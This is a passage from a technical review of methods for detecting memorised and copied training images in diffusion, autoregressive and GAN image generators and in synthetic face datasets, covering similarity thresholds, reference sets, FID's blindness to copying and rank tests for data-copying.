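They also measured the detector's false alarm rate by running it on real scans that the generator had not trained on. It wrongly classed 2.2% of these as memorised with 1,000 synthetic brain scans, and 5.9% with 10,000 synthetic X-rays. Both figures are far below those in the table. Doubling the number of synthetic scans raised the rates to 4.6% and 9.5%, so comparisons between models by this method should use the same number of generated images from each.

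Two experts examined 50 X-rays that the detector had classed as copies. Each rejected six and judged most of the others to be copies with small structural differences, such as missing small vessels. One expert judged only 6 to be exact copies apart from changes like rotation or contrast, and the other judged 13 to be.

A larger training set lowered the share of X-rays that were memorised, and so the risk to each patient, but raised the total number memorised. Models trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 images, with the same number of passes through each set, memorised about 2,700, 3,300 and 3,500 of them.

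### Signals inside the model

A search requires the training images, and it cannot begin until the model has finished a picture. Wen and colleagues found a signal that avoids both problems. It is the prompt-dependent part of the noise prediction, which is the difference between the two predictions that classifier-free guidance combines. They average its size over T steps:

d = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ε(yₜ, prompt) − ε(yₜ, no prompt)‖

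Here yₜ is the noisy image at step t, and ε is the network's guess at the noise. The value of d is small for an ordinary prompt, where much of the layout and colour comes from the starting noise, and large for a memorised prompt, which gives nearly the same picture whatever the starting noise. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the model's prediction of the clean image for a memorised caption can be close to the training image at the first step.

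Wen and colleagues tested the signal on 500 prompts that Webster had found to produce copies from Stable Diffusion 1. They compared these with 2,000 prompts they assumed to be harmless, taken from a prompt-sharing website, a set of photo captions, a generator of random text and LAION. Using 32 images per prompt and the first ten steps, the AUC was 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, the method caught 98.8% of the memorised ones. With one image and one step, the AUC was 0.960, and the method caught 76% and took about 0.2 seconds.

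Low variety across random seeds is another signal, which an outsider can measure without access to the network's predictions. It performed worse on the same prompts. With 32 finished images per prompt, measuring variety with SSCD gave an AUC of 0.940 and detected 53% of the memorised prompts. Tiled pixel distance gave an AUC of 0.681 and detected 27%. Template copies probably account for part of the gap, since their colours can change from one output to the next.

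Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, began from the observation that memorised prompts often gave visibly damaged pictures with Stable Diffusion's default sampler. They traced the damage to unusually large changes in the autoencoder code from one step to the next. Their method first runs 50 ordinary prompts and records the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of the size of the change at each step t. If δₜ is the change for a new prompt, its score is

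S = maxₜ | ‖δₜ‖ − μₜ | / σₜ

For example, if the changes at some step average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a change of 13 gives a score of 6. The 50 prompts serve the same purpose as a reference set of images because they show how large the changes are when the model is not copying. The normal range was similar when Huang and colleagues took the prompts from other sources or used more of them.

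They treat scores up to 3 as normal and offer a proof that ordinary prompts will, with high probability, stay in this range throughout. The proof's upper limit on the probability of leaving the range is 2T · exp(−3²/2), which is 1.1 for 50 steps. Since no probability can exceed 1, the proof guarantees nothing at the settings they use, and the support for the method comes from experiments. The table gives the share of memorised prompts that each signal detected in their tests, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

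| Signal | SD 1.4, one seed | SD 1.4, eight seeds | SD 2.1, one seed | SD 2.1, eight seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-dependent part (Wen and colleagues) | 91.4% | 98.8% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Change in the code (Huang and colleagues) | 90.4% | 99.2% | 84.5% | 97.3% |
| Steadiness of attention to the prompt's words | 62.2% | 69.8% | 45.7% | 63.9% |

The top two rows have similar results because their signals are closely related. Huang and colleagues point out that the change in the code for a memorised prompt is roughly proportional to its prompt-dependent part. Their own signal has slightly higher AUCs on Stable Diffusion 2.1 but detects fewer memorised prompts at this threshold. It is mainly useful for preventing copies, because the sampler can correct the code as soon as the score becomes abnormal.

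All these results come from prompts that earlier searches had found, so they may not hold for kinds of copying that those searches missed. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that copies of only part of an image are harder to detect. False alarms would be another problem in everyday use. If one prompt in 10,000 is memorised, a detector with the best error rates reported by Wen and colleagues would flag 99 of the 100 memorised prompts in a million, along with about 10,000 that are not memorised.

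None of these signals identifies the copied image, so an auditor who wants to know whose photograph a model has reproduced must still search the training data. Looking up the prompt among the training captions is quick, but it fails when the copied image had a different caption, as in the audit by Somepalli and colleagues. Wen and colleagues can trace a large d to particular words in the prompt, which helps a user reword it but does not identify the image.

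A high score does not prove that a given output is a copy. When Huang and colleagues tried one seed per prompt, only 57% of the known memorised prompts gave an output with an SSCD similarity above 0.5. Also, d is undefined for models without prompts, such as the medical ones.

### Newer models

Much of the evidence on text-to-image models still comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) explain that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model for which researchers have published a comprehensive set of memorised prompts. They add that developers now train on more carefully selected collections with fewer duplicates, which reduces copying. The rates found for Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore cannot be taken as the rates for current models. Even for the older model, the number of copies found depends heavily on what counts as a copy.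 Majhi and Bagchi examined 61 images that Stable Diffusion is known to have memorised, and only 5 had an output close enough to pass their strict pixel test. Most of the other resemblances were in layout.

Researchers have also measured copying in autoregressive image generators. Most of these models represent an image as a sequence of tokens, each standing for an entry in a fixed list of visual patterns. The network predicts the tokens in order, much as a language model predicts words, and a decoder turns them into pixels. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested three families of these models, all trained on ImageNet. VAR predicts a coarse version of the image and then finer ones, RAR predicts one token at a time, and MAR uses a small diffusion model to produce its tokens.

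Their method uses these models' ability to complete an image from its beginning. They first gave the model each training image as tokens and measured how well it predicted them in a single pass. They kept the five best-predicted images in each of the 1,000 classes. For each of these 5,000 candidates, they supplied only the first few tokens, let the model generate the rest, and counted the result as a copy if its SSCD similarity to the original was at least 0.75. The largest VAR model, with 2.1 billion weights, reproduced 698 images, while the largest RAR model reproduced 36 and the largest MAR model 5. They extracted none from the smaller versions.

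The procedure reproduced no images from the held-out set, so the part of each image given to the model cannot explain the matches on its own. The models must have stored something about the 698. The VAR and RAR models both reproduced five of the same training images, which suggests that some pictures are easier to memorise than others. Many of the copied pictures had an unusual background for their class, and the authors suspect that the part of it in the first tokens was enough for the model to reproduce the rest of the image.

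The 698 copies are 14% of the candidates, but this rate does not apply to ordinary use, since users do not normally supply the beginning of a training image. It also does not show that autoregressive models copy more than diffusion models. Kowalczuk and colleagues contrast their 5,000 attempts with the 175 million images that Carlini and colleagues generated, but Carlini and colleagues used only captions as prompts.

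Where memorisation arises also depends on the model's design. Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, found that it begins early in models that work from coarse to fine and deepens as the resolution increases. In models that predict one token at a time, it is concentrated in the later stages. Intervening on the components that memorised most made training images much harder to extract, with little loss of image quality.

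### When a search finds nothing

If an audit finds no copies among n outputs, we can be 95% confident that the copying rate is below about 3/n for the same prompts and settings. For 10,000 outputs, that is 0.03%. This assumes the search finds every copy. If it finds only half of them, the limit doubles, and if the copied images are outside the search set, the audit gives no limit.

We learn much less about any particular training image. An image that the model reproduces once in a million outputs has only a 1% chance of turning up among 10,000. The method of Carlini and colleagues can also miss copied images, because it requires ten nearly identical outputs out of 500. If the model reproduced an image in 1% of the outputs for its caption, we would expect five copies, and the method would miss the image about 97% of the time.

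For this reason, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, start from the image instead of from the outputs. Their method looks for a range of starting noise from which the model always reproduces the image. It describes this range by a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each number i in the noise, and computes

score = ½ · Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1)

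The score measures how far this range is from the standard bell curve the sampler normally draws from, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every number. A score of 0 would mean that practically any noise produces the image. If every mean is 0 but every standard deviation has to be as small as 0.1, each number adds 1.8 to the score, and ordinary sampling would almost never produce the image. For text-to-image models, the method also searches for a suitable input to replace the prompt, so the auditor does not need to know the caption.

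*Finding DoRI* shows that a model can still reproduce training images even when a search using their captions finds no copies. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a set of images that it reproduces almost exactly from their captions. Two existing methods, NeMo and Wanda, try to prevent this by deleting the weights that seem responsible. The captions still reproduced 20% of the images after NeMo and none after Wanda. Kowalczuk and colleagues then gradually adjusted the numbers that represent each caption inside the model to make the original image more likely. This recovered 99% of the images after NeMo and 72% after Wanda.

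Such a search needs a control, because with enough adjustment a model can produce almost any picture. They ran the same procedure on images the model had not memorised. Within the 50 steps they allowed, the procedure reproduced at most 2% of these images. It needed more than 500 steps to reproduce an arbitrary image reliably.

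## Why a similarity score needs a reference set: the case of faces

Many searches for copies rest on a short argument:

1. A generated image resembles a training image.
2. The similarity score of the pair exceeds a threshold.
3. Therefore, the model copied the training image.

To conclude from a high similarity score that the model copied a training image, we also need to know that such a score would be unlikely if the model had never used that image. Suppose 90% of copies score above the threshold. A high score then multiplies the odds of copying by 90 if only 1% of other outputs score that high, but leaves the odds unchanged if 90% do. A reference set lets us measure how images score when the model has not copied them, which we cannot learn from the matching pair alone.

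Faces are a good test of this argument because strangers can look very alike. A face recogniser is a network that computes similar embeddings for photographs of the same person, even if the pose or lighting differs. It counts two photographs as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that exceed this threshold. A low false match rate does not supply the missing premise, because it applies to random pairs, while a search for copies picks out the most similar pair it can find. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) compared 15,455 people who were not twins and found that, by its measure, 39.8% of them had at least one look-alike in the collection who resembled them as much as the average identical twin resembles the other.

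### Generated faces and their training photographs

In 2021, Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn looked for identity leakage in StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr (*This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*). They generated 70,000 faces, then formed 28,547 pairs of real faces and 57,094 pairs of one real and one generated face. They reasoned that if identities leak, generated faces should on average be more similar to real faces than real faces are to each other.

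Two of their five recognisers, ArcFace and SphereFace, gave this result. Two others gave the opposite result, with generated faces slightly further away, and the fifth showed no significant difference. The recognisers' accuracy does not explain the disagreement, since ArcFace and SphereFace ranked second and fourth.

When ArcFace scored the similarity of faces, 1 in 1,000 pairs of real faces exceeded the threshold. Pairs of one real and one generated face exceeded it 6.6 times as often. Tinsley and colleagues concluded that people in the training set were 6.6 times more likely to be falsely matched than people outside it. But StyleGAN2's developers had trained it on all 70,000 portraits, so the real people in both groups of pairs were all in the training set.

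The ArcFace result may have another explanation. To improve image quality, Tinsley and colleagues used a setting that keeps generated faces fairly close to the model's average face. An average-looking face tends to be closer than a random one to everybody, including people whose photographs the developers never used. For example, if random faces have an average cosine similarity of 0.04 to one another, an embedding that points in their average direction has an average similarity of √0.04 = 0.2 to them. A generator that produced only this face would seem to leak identities without reproducing anybody. Comparing the generated faces with portraits kept out of training could have tested this explanation. If they were as close to those portraits as to the training images, memorisation could not explain the result.

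In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) looked at the closest matches instead of random pairs. They studied six synthetic face datasets, which researchers publish so that others can train face recognisers without photographs of real people. For each dataset, they compared every image with every photograph in the generator's training set and inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs. In all six, they found pairs that several observers unanimously accepted as leaks. Some synthetic images were nearly identical to the training photograph, which is hard to explain by chance.

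They also reported that almost every synthetic image had a training photograph similar enough to count as the same person, at a threshold with a false match rate of 0.01%, but they did not conclude that almost every image was a leak. They considered visual inspection necessary because, even among the most similar pairs, some showed children, whom both recognisers and people find hard to tell apart, some had a synthetic image with no face, and others did not convince the observers. However, they did not search any photographs that the generators had never used, so neither the scores nor the observers' judgements had a reference set.

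### The best match among many

If each comparison has a probability q of producing a false match, a search of N photographs produces Nq false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Three of the six datasets came from generators trained on CASIA-WebFace, which contains about 494,000 photographs of celebrities. At a false match rate of 0.01%, we would expect 49 false matches for each synthetic face. Even with the 70,000 portraits in FFHQ, we would expect 7, and the probability of at least one would be 99.9%. Almost every synthetic image had a match, but this is roughly what we would expect without any leakage.

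A search of all of CASIA-WebFace would need a false match rate of about 1 in 10 million per pair to keep the probability of any false match at 5%. To establish a rate that low, a common rule requires a test large enough to expect at least ten false matches, which here means 100 million independent comparisons. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to face recognition in *Contamination at the Operating Point*.

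Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the best matches directly. They wanted to know which people in one collection of photographs also appear in another, WebFace42M. They took 4,000 faces from WebFace42M, hid each person's own entry, and searched for the best match among about two million other people. The median similarity of these best matches was 0.396. They set their threshold at 0.521, which only 1 in 1,000 best matches exceeded, so the error rate of 0.1% applies to a whole search instead of a single pair. The difference can be large. For another of their recognisers, only 0.1% of pairs of different people scored above about 0.15, but the median best match among two million people scored 0.305.

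The threshold therefore has to suit the size of the search set. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, searched police photographs for the closest look-alikes of eight people. The average similarity of the best match was 0.18 among 500 images, 0.25 among 5,000 and 0.41 among 24,000. Eight people is a small sample, and the largest set came from a later version of the collection, so size may not be the only reason for the increase. But earlier studies they review found the same trend, and one found that the scores of correct matches hardly changed as more people were added.

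Their experiment also suggests that visual inspection becomes less reliable as the search set grows. Students studied photographs of a person, then looked for that person in a line-up that contained the best look-alike instead. They chose the look-alike in 8% of trials when it came from the smallest set, 9% for the middle set and 20% for the largest. The students had to rely on memory, whereas someone checking for copies can see both pictures at once, so these error rates do not apply directly to studies of generated faces.

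### Phantom leakage

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, repeated the usual measurement but also searched photographs that the generators had never used. They tested nine synthetic datasets against four collections of real faces, using five recognisers separately and together. They set each threshold so that 0.1% of pairs of different people in LFW, a standard face recognition test, scored above it. They counted the synthetic images whose similarity to the closest real photograph exceeded the threshold. They call apparent leakage from unused photographs *phantom leakage*.

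The table shows the results for all five recognisers combined. A collection counts as used if the developers trained the generator on it, or if it shaped the information that specifies whose face to produce. The ranges are across synthetic datasets.

| Real collection | Photographs | Expected false matches per face | Images over threshold, collection used | Images over threshold, collection unused |
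|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M | 4.2 million | 4,200 | 100% | 100% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 494,000 | 494 | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | about 200,000 | 200 | 8.8–11.8% | 13.6–37.7% |
| FFHQ | 70,000 | 70 | 26.2–76.9% | 23.1–25.1% |

For WebFace4M and CASIA-WebFace, almost every synthetic image had a match, whether or not the generator had used the collection, so the measurement cannot be used to detect leakage from either. For CelebA, the two datasets whose generators had used it had the lowest figures of all nine. Only the FFHQ figures were in the expected order, with higher figures for generators that had used the collection, but the lowest of these was barely above the highest figure for a generator that had not.

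Borsukiewicz and colleagues used EdgeFace, one of the recognisers, to compare photographs in CASIA-WebFace with their closest matches among photographs of other people. These pairs of real faces also exceeded the threshold, and they were more similar than the pairs of synthetic and real faces. By the usual reasoning, these photographs of different people would count as copies of one another.

The choice of recogniser can also change the result greatly. The synthetic dataset HyperFace was developed using CelebA, and the share of its images with a match in CelebA was 0.3% with one recogniser, 57.4% with another and 97.4% with a third. Unreliable thresholds may partly explain the differences. The LFW test contains only 3,000 pairs of different people, so a threshold set for a false match rate of 0.1% depends on the three most similar pairs.

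The size of the search set explains much of the phantom leakage. At a false match rate of 0.1%, each face should have about 494 false matches in CASIA-WebFace, so it would be surprising if a synthetic face had none. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the same calculation gives 70 false matches in FFHQ and about 200 in CelebA. Nearly every synthetic image should therefore have a match there too, but most do not.

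One reason is that comparisons are not independent. A face that resembles one photograph of an actor probably resembles others of the same actor, so false matches come in clusters and some faces have none. This cannot explain the FFHQ figures, because each portrait in FFHQ shows a different person. The false match rate of 1 in 1,000 measured on LFW probably does not apply to these comparisons. If a quarter of synthetic images have a match among 70,000 independent comparisons, the false match rate is about 1 in 240,000. Cropping may explain part of the difference, since Dai and colleagues warn that thresholds do not apply to photographs that are cropped differently.

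### When unused photographs are not independent

Some phantom leakage may be real leakage, because face collections scraped from the web often contain the same celebrities. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) reports that the photographs in CASIA-WebFace came from the film database IMDb, and that the makers of WebFace4M searched for names from IMDb and another database. If a generator trained on CASIA-WebFace reproduces an actor's face, the generated face may match a photograph of the same actor in WebFace4M, even though the developers never used WebFace4M.

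The overlap between such collections can be large. In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) found that 47% of the people they checked in LFW also appeared in MS1MV2, a large training collection for face recognisers. They also found that 384 LFW photographs had a duplicate or near-duplicate in MS1MV2. Dai and colleagues flagged 88.6% of the people in a later version of MS1MV2 as present in WebFace42M.

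But shared celebrities probably don't explain all the phantom leakage. The generators behind SynFace and SynMulti-PIE, two of the synthetic datasets, were trained only on FFHQ, a set of Flickr portraits. Every image in both datasets still had a match in CASIA-WebFace and in WebFace4M. For shared people to explain this, every synthetic face would have to resemble someone who appears in both FFHQ and the celebrity collections.

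*Beyond Real Faces* gives an example of how hard it is to trace the source of a match. The synthetic dataset GANDiffFace contained some very close matches to CASIA-WebFace. Because GANDiffFace was based on FFHQ, the study took these as a sign that FFHQ and CASIA-WebFace overlap. But Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel point out that GANDiffFace's creators also used a second generator, trained on web images from LAION. The matches could have come from those images instead.

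### Scaled Overlap

Borsukiewicz and colleagues proposed a measure called Scaled Overlap to allow for natural resemblance. It adapts a rank test for data-copying that normally requires a held-out set. When a generator is trained on a whole collection, no such set remains, so Scaled Overlap uses the similarity between different real people as the reference.

For each synthetic image, they find the most similar photograph in the real collection. For each real photograph, they find the most similar photograph of a different person in the same collection. They average the scores of the five recognisers and calculate

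SO = 100 · ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx

Here f_S is the distribution of best-match scores for synthetic images, and F_R(x) is the share of real photographs whose best-match score is at most x. The result is the probability, as a percentage, that a random synthetic image has a closer match than a random real photograph does. This equals the AUC multiplied by 100.

For example, suppose the best-match scores of four real photographs are 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and those of two synthetic images are 0.35 and 0.45. The first synthetic image scores higher than one of the four photographs (25%) and the second scores higher than two (50%), so the Scaled Overlap is the average, 37.5. A result of 50 means synthetic images are typically as close to their nearest real photographs as different real people are to each other. Borsukiewicz and colleagues treat a result above 50 as evidence of leakage from the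 collection as a whole.

Scaled Overlap deals with the problem of search-set size, because both searches cover almost the same photographs. It can also compare identities instead of images: Borsukiewicz and colleagues average each person's image embeddings, rescale each average to length 1, and compare the averages. The table shows the results for CASIA-WebFace.

| Synthetic dataset | CASIA-WebFace used? | Images over the usual threshold | Scaled Overlap, images | Scaled Overlap, identities |
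|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFace2 | Yes | 100% | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | Yes | 100% | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| CemiFace | Yes | 100% | 19.3 | 44.4 |
| DCFace | Yes | 100% | 20.4 | 43.4 |
| SynFace | No | 100% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| IDiff-Face | No | 100% | 8.4 | 15.6 |
| SynMulti-PIE | No | 100% | 11.8 | 15.2 |
| Digi2Real | No | 100% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| HyperFace | No | 100% | 5.3 | 5.1 |

Only three of the 36 pairings of a synthetic dataset with a real collection scored above 50 for identities, and in all three the real collection had been used in making the synthetic dataset. Two of these pairings, those for SFace2 and IDNet, are in the table. The third is CemiFace with WebFace4M, which influenced the identities given to CemiFace's generator.

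SFace2 and IDNet score well below 50 for individual images, so their images are not unusually close to particular photographs. But the average of one synthetic person's images tends to be close to a real person, plausibly because both generators learned to produce faces from labels that each stood for a real person in CASIA-WebFace.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested their measure by adding known leaks. They took 100,000 HyperFace images, mixed in real photographs, and removed those photographs from the real collection before searching it. This imitates a generator that produces a new picture of someone in its training set. If p is the share of added photographs, the result should be

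SO(p) = (1 − p) · SO_synthetic + p · SO_leak

The measured values rose in a straight line. This follows from the formula because Scaled Overlap is an average over images, so the rise is weak evidence that the measure can detect leaks made by a generator. The check also confirmed that real photographs alone score about 50. In FFHQ, each photograph counts as a different person, so an added photograph has no other picture of the same person to match.

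By the same formula, a score below 50 does not rule out leakage. Suppose ordinary synthetic images score 5 and leaked ones score 95. If a fifth of the images are leaked, the overall score is only 23, and it reaches 50 only when half are leaked. Scaled Overlap also cannot identify whose faces have leaked. For that, Borsukiewicz and colleagues still recommend examining the most similar pairs.

### What is lost without a held-out set

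If the generated faces were unusually average, blurred or differently cropped, this would affect their similarity to both training and held-out photographs. Scaled Overlap compares synthetic images with real ones in one search and real images with real ones in the other, so these effects would not cancel out.

These scores can hide leakage. None of the nine synthetic datasets scored above 2.3 with CelebA, and the two whose generators had used CelebA scored 0.0 and 0.1 for identities. Synthetic faces are evidently much further from CelebA's photographs than those photographs are from each other, so moderate leakage could easily go unnoticed. The opposite error is also possible, because a generator that produces mostly average-looking faces could score above 50 without reproducing anybody.

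The recognisers can also distort the comparison. Dai and colleagues found that a recogniser gives lower scores to the closest look-alikes among people it was trained on. For those people, one pair in a million scored above 0.31, compared with 0.53 for people it had not seen. One of the recognisers that Borsukiewicz and colleagues used was trained on CASIA-WebFace, and two others on a collection that includes some of its images. This training could make the real people in CASIA-WebFace seem less alike and so raise the Scaled Overlap of any synthetic dataset. The five datasets whose generators never used CASIA-WebFace had low scores, which suggests that this effect is not enough by itself to produce a score above 50, but it could have contributed to IDNet's 57.1.

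Errors in the labels, by contrast, lower the Scaled Overlap. If a collection lists the same person under two names, the search for a different person may find another photograph of the same one, which makes natural resemblance seem greater than it is. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit slightly below 50.

The datasets that never used CASIA-WebFace provide another reference, scoring between 5.1 and 20.8 for identities. The four that used it scored between 43.4 and 68.5. By this comparison, DCFace and CemiFace also stand out, although both scored below 50. But a generator can learn a collection's general look, such as its lighting and mix of people, without memorising any individual. Held-out people from CASIA-WebFace would help to distinguish this from memorisation.

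Researchers who train the generator themselves can make this comparison. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists*, trained GANs on photographs of 30 to 880 people from a collection of 8,631 and left out the rest. They trained a separate network on different photographs to recognise all 8,631 people, then used it to assign each of about 17,000 generated faces to the person it most resembled. Since every face was assigned to somebody, a match alone was not evidence that the GAN had been trained on that person. They flagged people who were matched more than 20 times, ten times the average.

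With 58 people in the training set, 80% of the people flagged for one of the GANs were in the training set, compared with 0.7% expected by guessing. With 880 people, the figure was at most 14%, compared with 10% by guessing. But adding more people did not protect those who appeared unusually often. When Webster and colleagues trained a GAN on 300 photographs each of 80 people and 20 each of 2,000 others, 56% of the people they flagged were among the 80, compared with 0.9% expected by guessing.

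## Testing whether outputs lie closer to the training set than new images do

Webster and colleagues could distinguish leaked identities from chance resemblance because they had kept most of the people in their collection out of training. Held-out images of any kind allow the same comparison, but the score developers most often report does not involve such a comparison, and a model can improve its score by copying training images.

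### Why FID rewards copying

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a whole set of generated images with a whole set of real ones. Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, first turns every image into an embedding. The score is

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(Σᵣ Σ₉)^½ )

where the subscript r stands for the real images and 9 for the generated ones. Each μ is an average embedding, each Σ is a matrix that records how the numbers in the embeddings vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better. If an embedding were a single number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

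The formula contains only averages and spreads. A model that outputs its training images at random has practically the same averages and spreads as the training set, so its FID is close to 0. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, compared a GAN with a stored copy of the training set:

| Score (lower is better) | GAN | Stored training set |
|---|---|---|
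| FID, compared with training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID, compared with test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| CNN divergence, compared with training images | 12.8 | 0.00017 |
| CNN divergence, compared with test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Using held-out test images as the real set does not help much, because the training images are also a good sample of real photographs. Gulrajani and colleagues point out that if m outputs are enough to calculate a score accurately, the score cannot distinguish a good model from one that has memorised about m² good images, since m random draws from m² images contain few repeats, if any. For a training set of 50,000 images, m is only about 224.

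Their alternative, the CNN divergence in the table, comes from training a new network to tell a model's outputs from real images. Training can use about ten million images, enough for the network to fit the stored pictures individually and so recognise them. The GAN does better only in the last row, which combines this large sample with held-out images.

People have exploited this weakness of FID. *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on the data science site Kaggle in which 924 teams trained models on 20,579 photographs to generate pictures of dogs. The organisers labelled the top 1,000 entries by hand and found that memorising training images was the most pronounced form of cheating. Some entrants submitted the training photographs. Others built GANs designed to memorise, by training the discriminator on training images alone, then freezing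 it and training the generator.

The organisers had expected this, so they penalised entries whose outputs were too similar to training images. For each output, they took 1 minus its cosine similarity to the most similar training image, then averaged these distances across the entry to get s. If s was below a threshold, they multiplied the entry's FID by about 1/s, so an entry with s = 0.1 scored about ten times worse. The penalty separated most cheats from honest entries and cut the time needed for manual review to about a fifth. But because s is an average, an entry that mixed copies with pictures unlike any training image could stay above the threshold.

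### A rank test on three sets of images

Scaled Overlap, described above, adapts a test from Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*. The original test uses training, held-out and generated images. For each held-out and each generated image, it measures the distance to the nearest training image. If A is this distance for a random held-out image and B the distance for a random generated one, the quantity of interest is

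Δ = Pr(B > A)

A model that perfectly matched the distribution the real images were drawn from would have a Δ of 1/2. A Δ well below 1/2 means that outputs tend to lie closer to the training set than new images do, which Meehan and colleagues call data-copying. A Δ well above 1/2 indicates underfitting, where the outputs are too far from real images.

Suppose four held-out images have distances of 4, 5, 6 and 7, and four generated images have distances of 1, 2, 3 and 8. The generated image is farther away in 4 of the 16 pairs, all involving the output at 8, so the estimate of Δ is 0.25. The estimate depends only on the order of the distances. If the last output were at 80 instead of 8, the average generated distance would rise from 3.5 to 21.5, above the held-out average of 5.5, but the estimate would still be 0.25.

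Let U be the number of pairs in which the generated image is farther away. With m generated and n held-out images, one can find U without comparing every pair: rank all the distances from smallest to largest, add up the ranks of the generated images, and subtract m(m + 1)/2. In the example, the generated images have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 8, which add up to 14, and 14 − 10 = 4. Under the null hypothesis that the model matches the source, U averages mn/2, and the standardised score is

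Z_U = (U − mn/2) / √( mn(m + n + 1) / 12 )

Here Z_U is (4 − 8) / √12, or about −1.15. When there are more than 20 images of each kind, Z_U approximately follows the standard bell curve under the null hypothesis, so a value of −5 would be extremely unlikely.

Four images of each kind are too few to draw a conclusion. Under the null hypothesis, the generated images are equally likely to have any four of the eight ranks. Of the 70 possible sets of ranks, 12 give a U of 4 or less, so a result at least this low would occur by chance 17% of the time. The bell curve would give 12%, which is one reason not to use it for such small samples. With 40 images of each kind and the same Δ of 0.25, Z_U would be −3.85, and a result at least that low would occur by chance about once in 17,000 tests.

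Very large samples have the opposite problem. If 10,000 outputs and 10,000 new images gave a Δ of 0.49, Z_U would be −2.45, which is statistically significant even though the outputs are hardly closer to the training set than the new images are. Z_U measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, so one should also report Δ to show how large the difference is.

### Testing each region separately

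A model may copy some kinds of image and do badly on others. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the training images into cells of similar images, assign every held-out and generated image to a cell, and calculate Z_U within each cell that contains enough outputs. Their summary score is the weighted average

C_T = Σ P(c) · Z_U(c) / Σ P(c)

where P(c) is the share of held-out images in cell c. A negative C_T indicates data-copying, but averaging can hide some of it. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, Z_U was −8.54 in one cell and +3.30 in another. If those were the only cells and had equal weight, C_T would be −2.62.

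C_T tests for copying, not for whether a model produces the right mix of images. Suppose real images are half cats and half dogs. A model that draws excellent new cats and no dogs has the wrong mix but has copied nothing, while one that outputs random training images has the right mix but copies everything. FID can detect the missing dogs but not the copying.

They checked the test on a kernel density estimate, a model whose copying they could control. It generates a point by picking a training point at random and adding bell-curve noise of width σ. The model repeats training points when σ is close to 0, produces badly blurred outputs when σ is large, and fits new data best at some value in between. They fitted it to 2,000 points arranged in two interlocking crescents, a standard test pattern. As σ fell below the best value, FID and two other scores that compare the sets as a whole barely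 changed. C_T was about 0 at the best σ and moved sharply away from 0 on either side.

An older method was less sensitive than C_T. It pools equal numbers of training and generated images and uses each image's nearest neighbour to guess whether the image is real or generated. Exact copying should push the accuracy towards 0, because the nearest neighbour of a copy is its original. But the experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had 50,000 training images and only 10,000 generated ones. Making the sets equal meant leaving out four fifths of the training images, including most of the copied originals. As a result, the models that copied most scored close to 0.5, the ideal value. C_T doesn't need sets of equal size, but it classified the best-fitting model for MNIST as slightly overfitted.

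They also trained twenty VAEs on MNIST, with codes of 5 to 100 numbers. C_T was negative for the largest models and positive for the smallest, and the models with a C_T near 0 fit held-out images best by a standard measure. These results are consistent with Majhi and Bagchi, who found no copies from VAEs, because outputs can lie systematically too close to the training set without any single one being close enough to count as a copy.

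The evidence from photographs is weaker. Meehan and colleagues tested BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, on coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. BigGAN has a setting called truncation, which redraws any random input number that is too far from 0. This makes the pictures better-looking but less varied. C_T was well below 0 except when there was almost no truncation. But they had only 50 held-out images per class and divided them among three cells, so at least one cell in each class must have had fewer than the 20 images needed for the bell curve to apply. The two cells shown as examples of data-copying had a Z_U of −1.46 and −1.00, and chance alone would produce values that low about 7% and 16% of the time. Truncation may also explain the negative scores without any memorisation, since typical pictures tend to lie close to many real ones, as average-looking faces do.

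### How copying can cancel out

Suppose 40% of a model's outputs are exact copies, which are always closer to the training set than held-out images are. If the other 60% are poor enough to be farther away than a held-out image 83% of the time, then Δ is 0.6 × 0.83, or about 0.5, and the rank test doesn't detect the copying. If only 10% of outputs are copies, the rest need to be farther away just 56% of the time to hide them.

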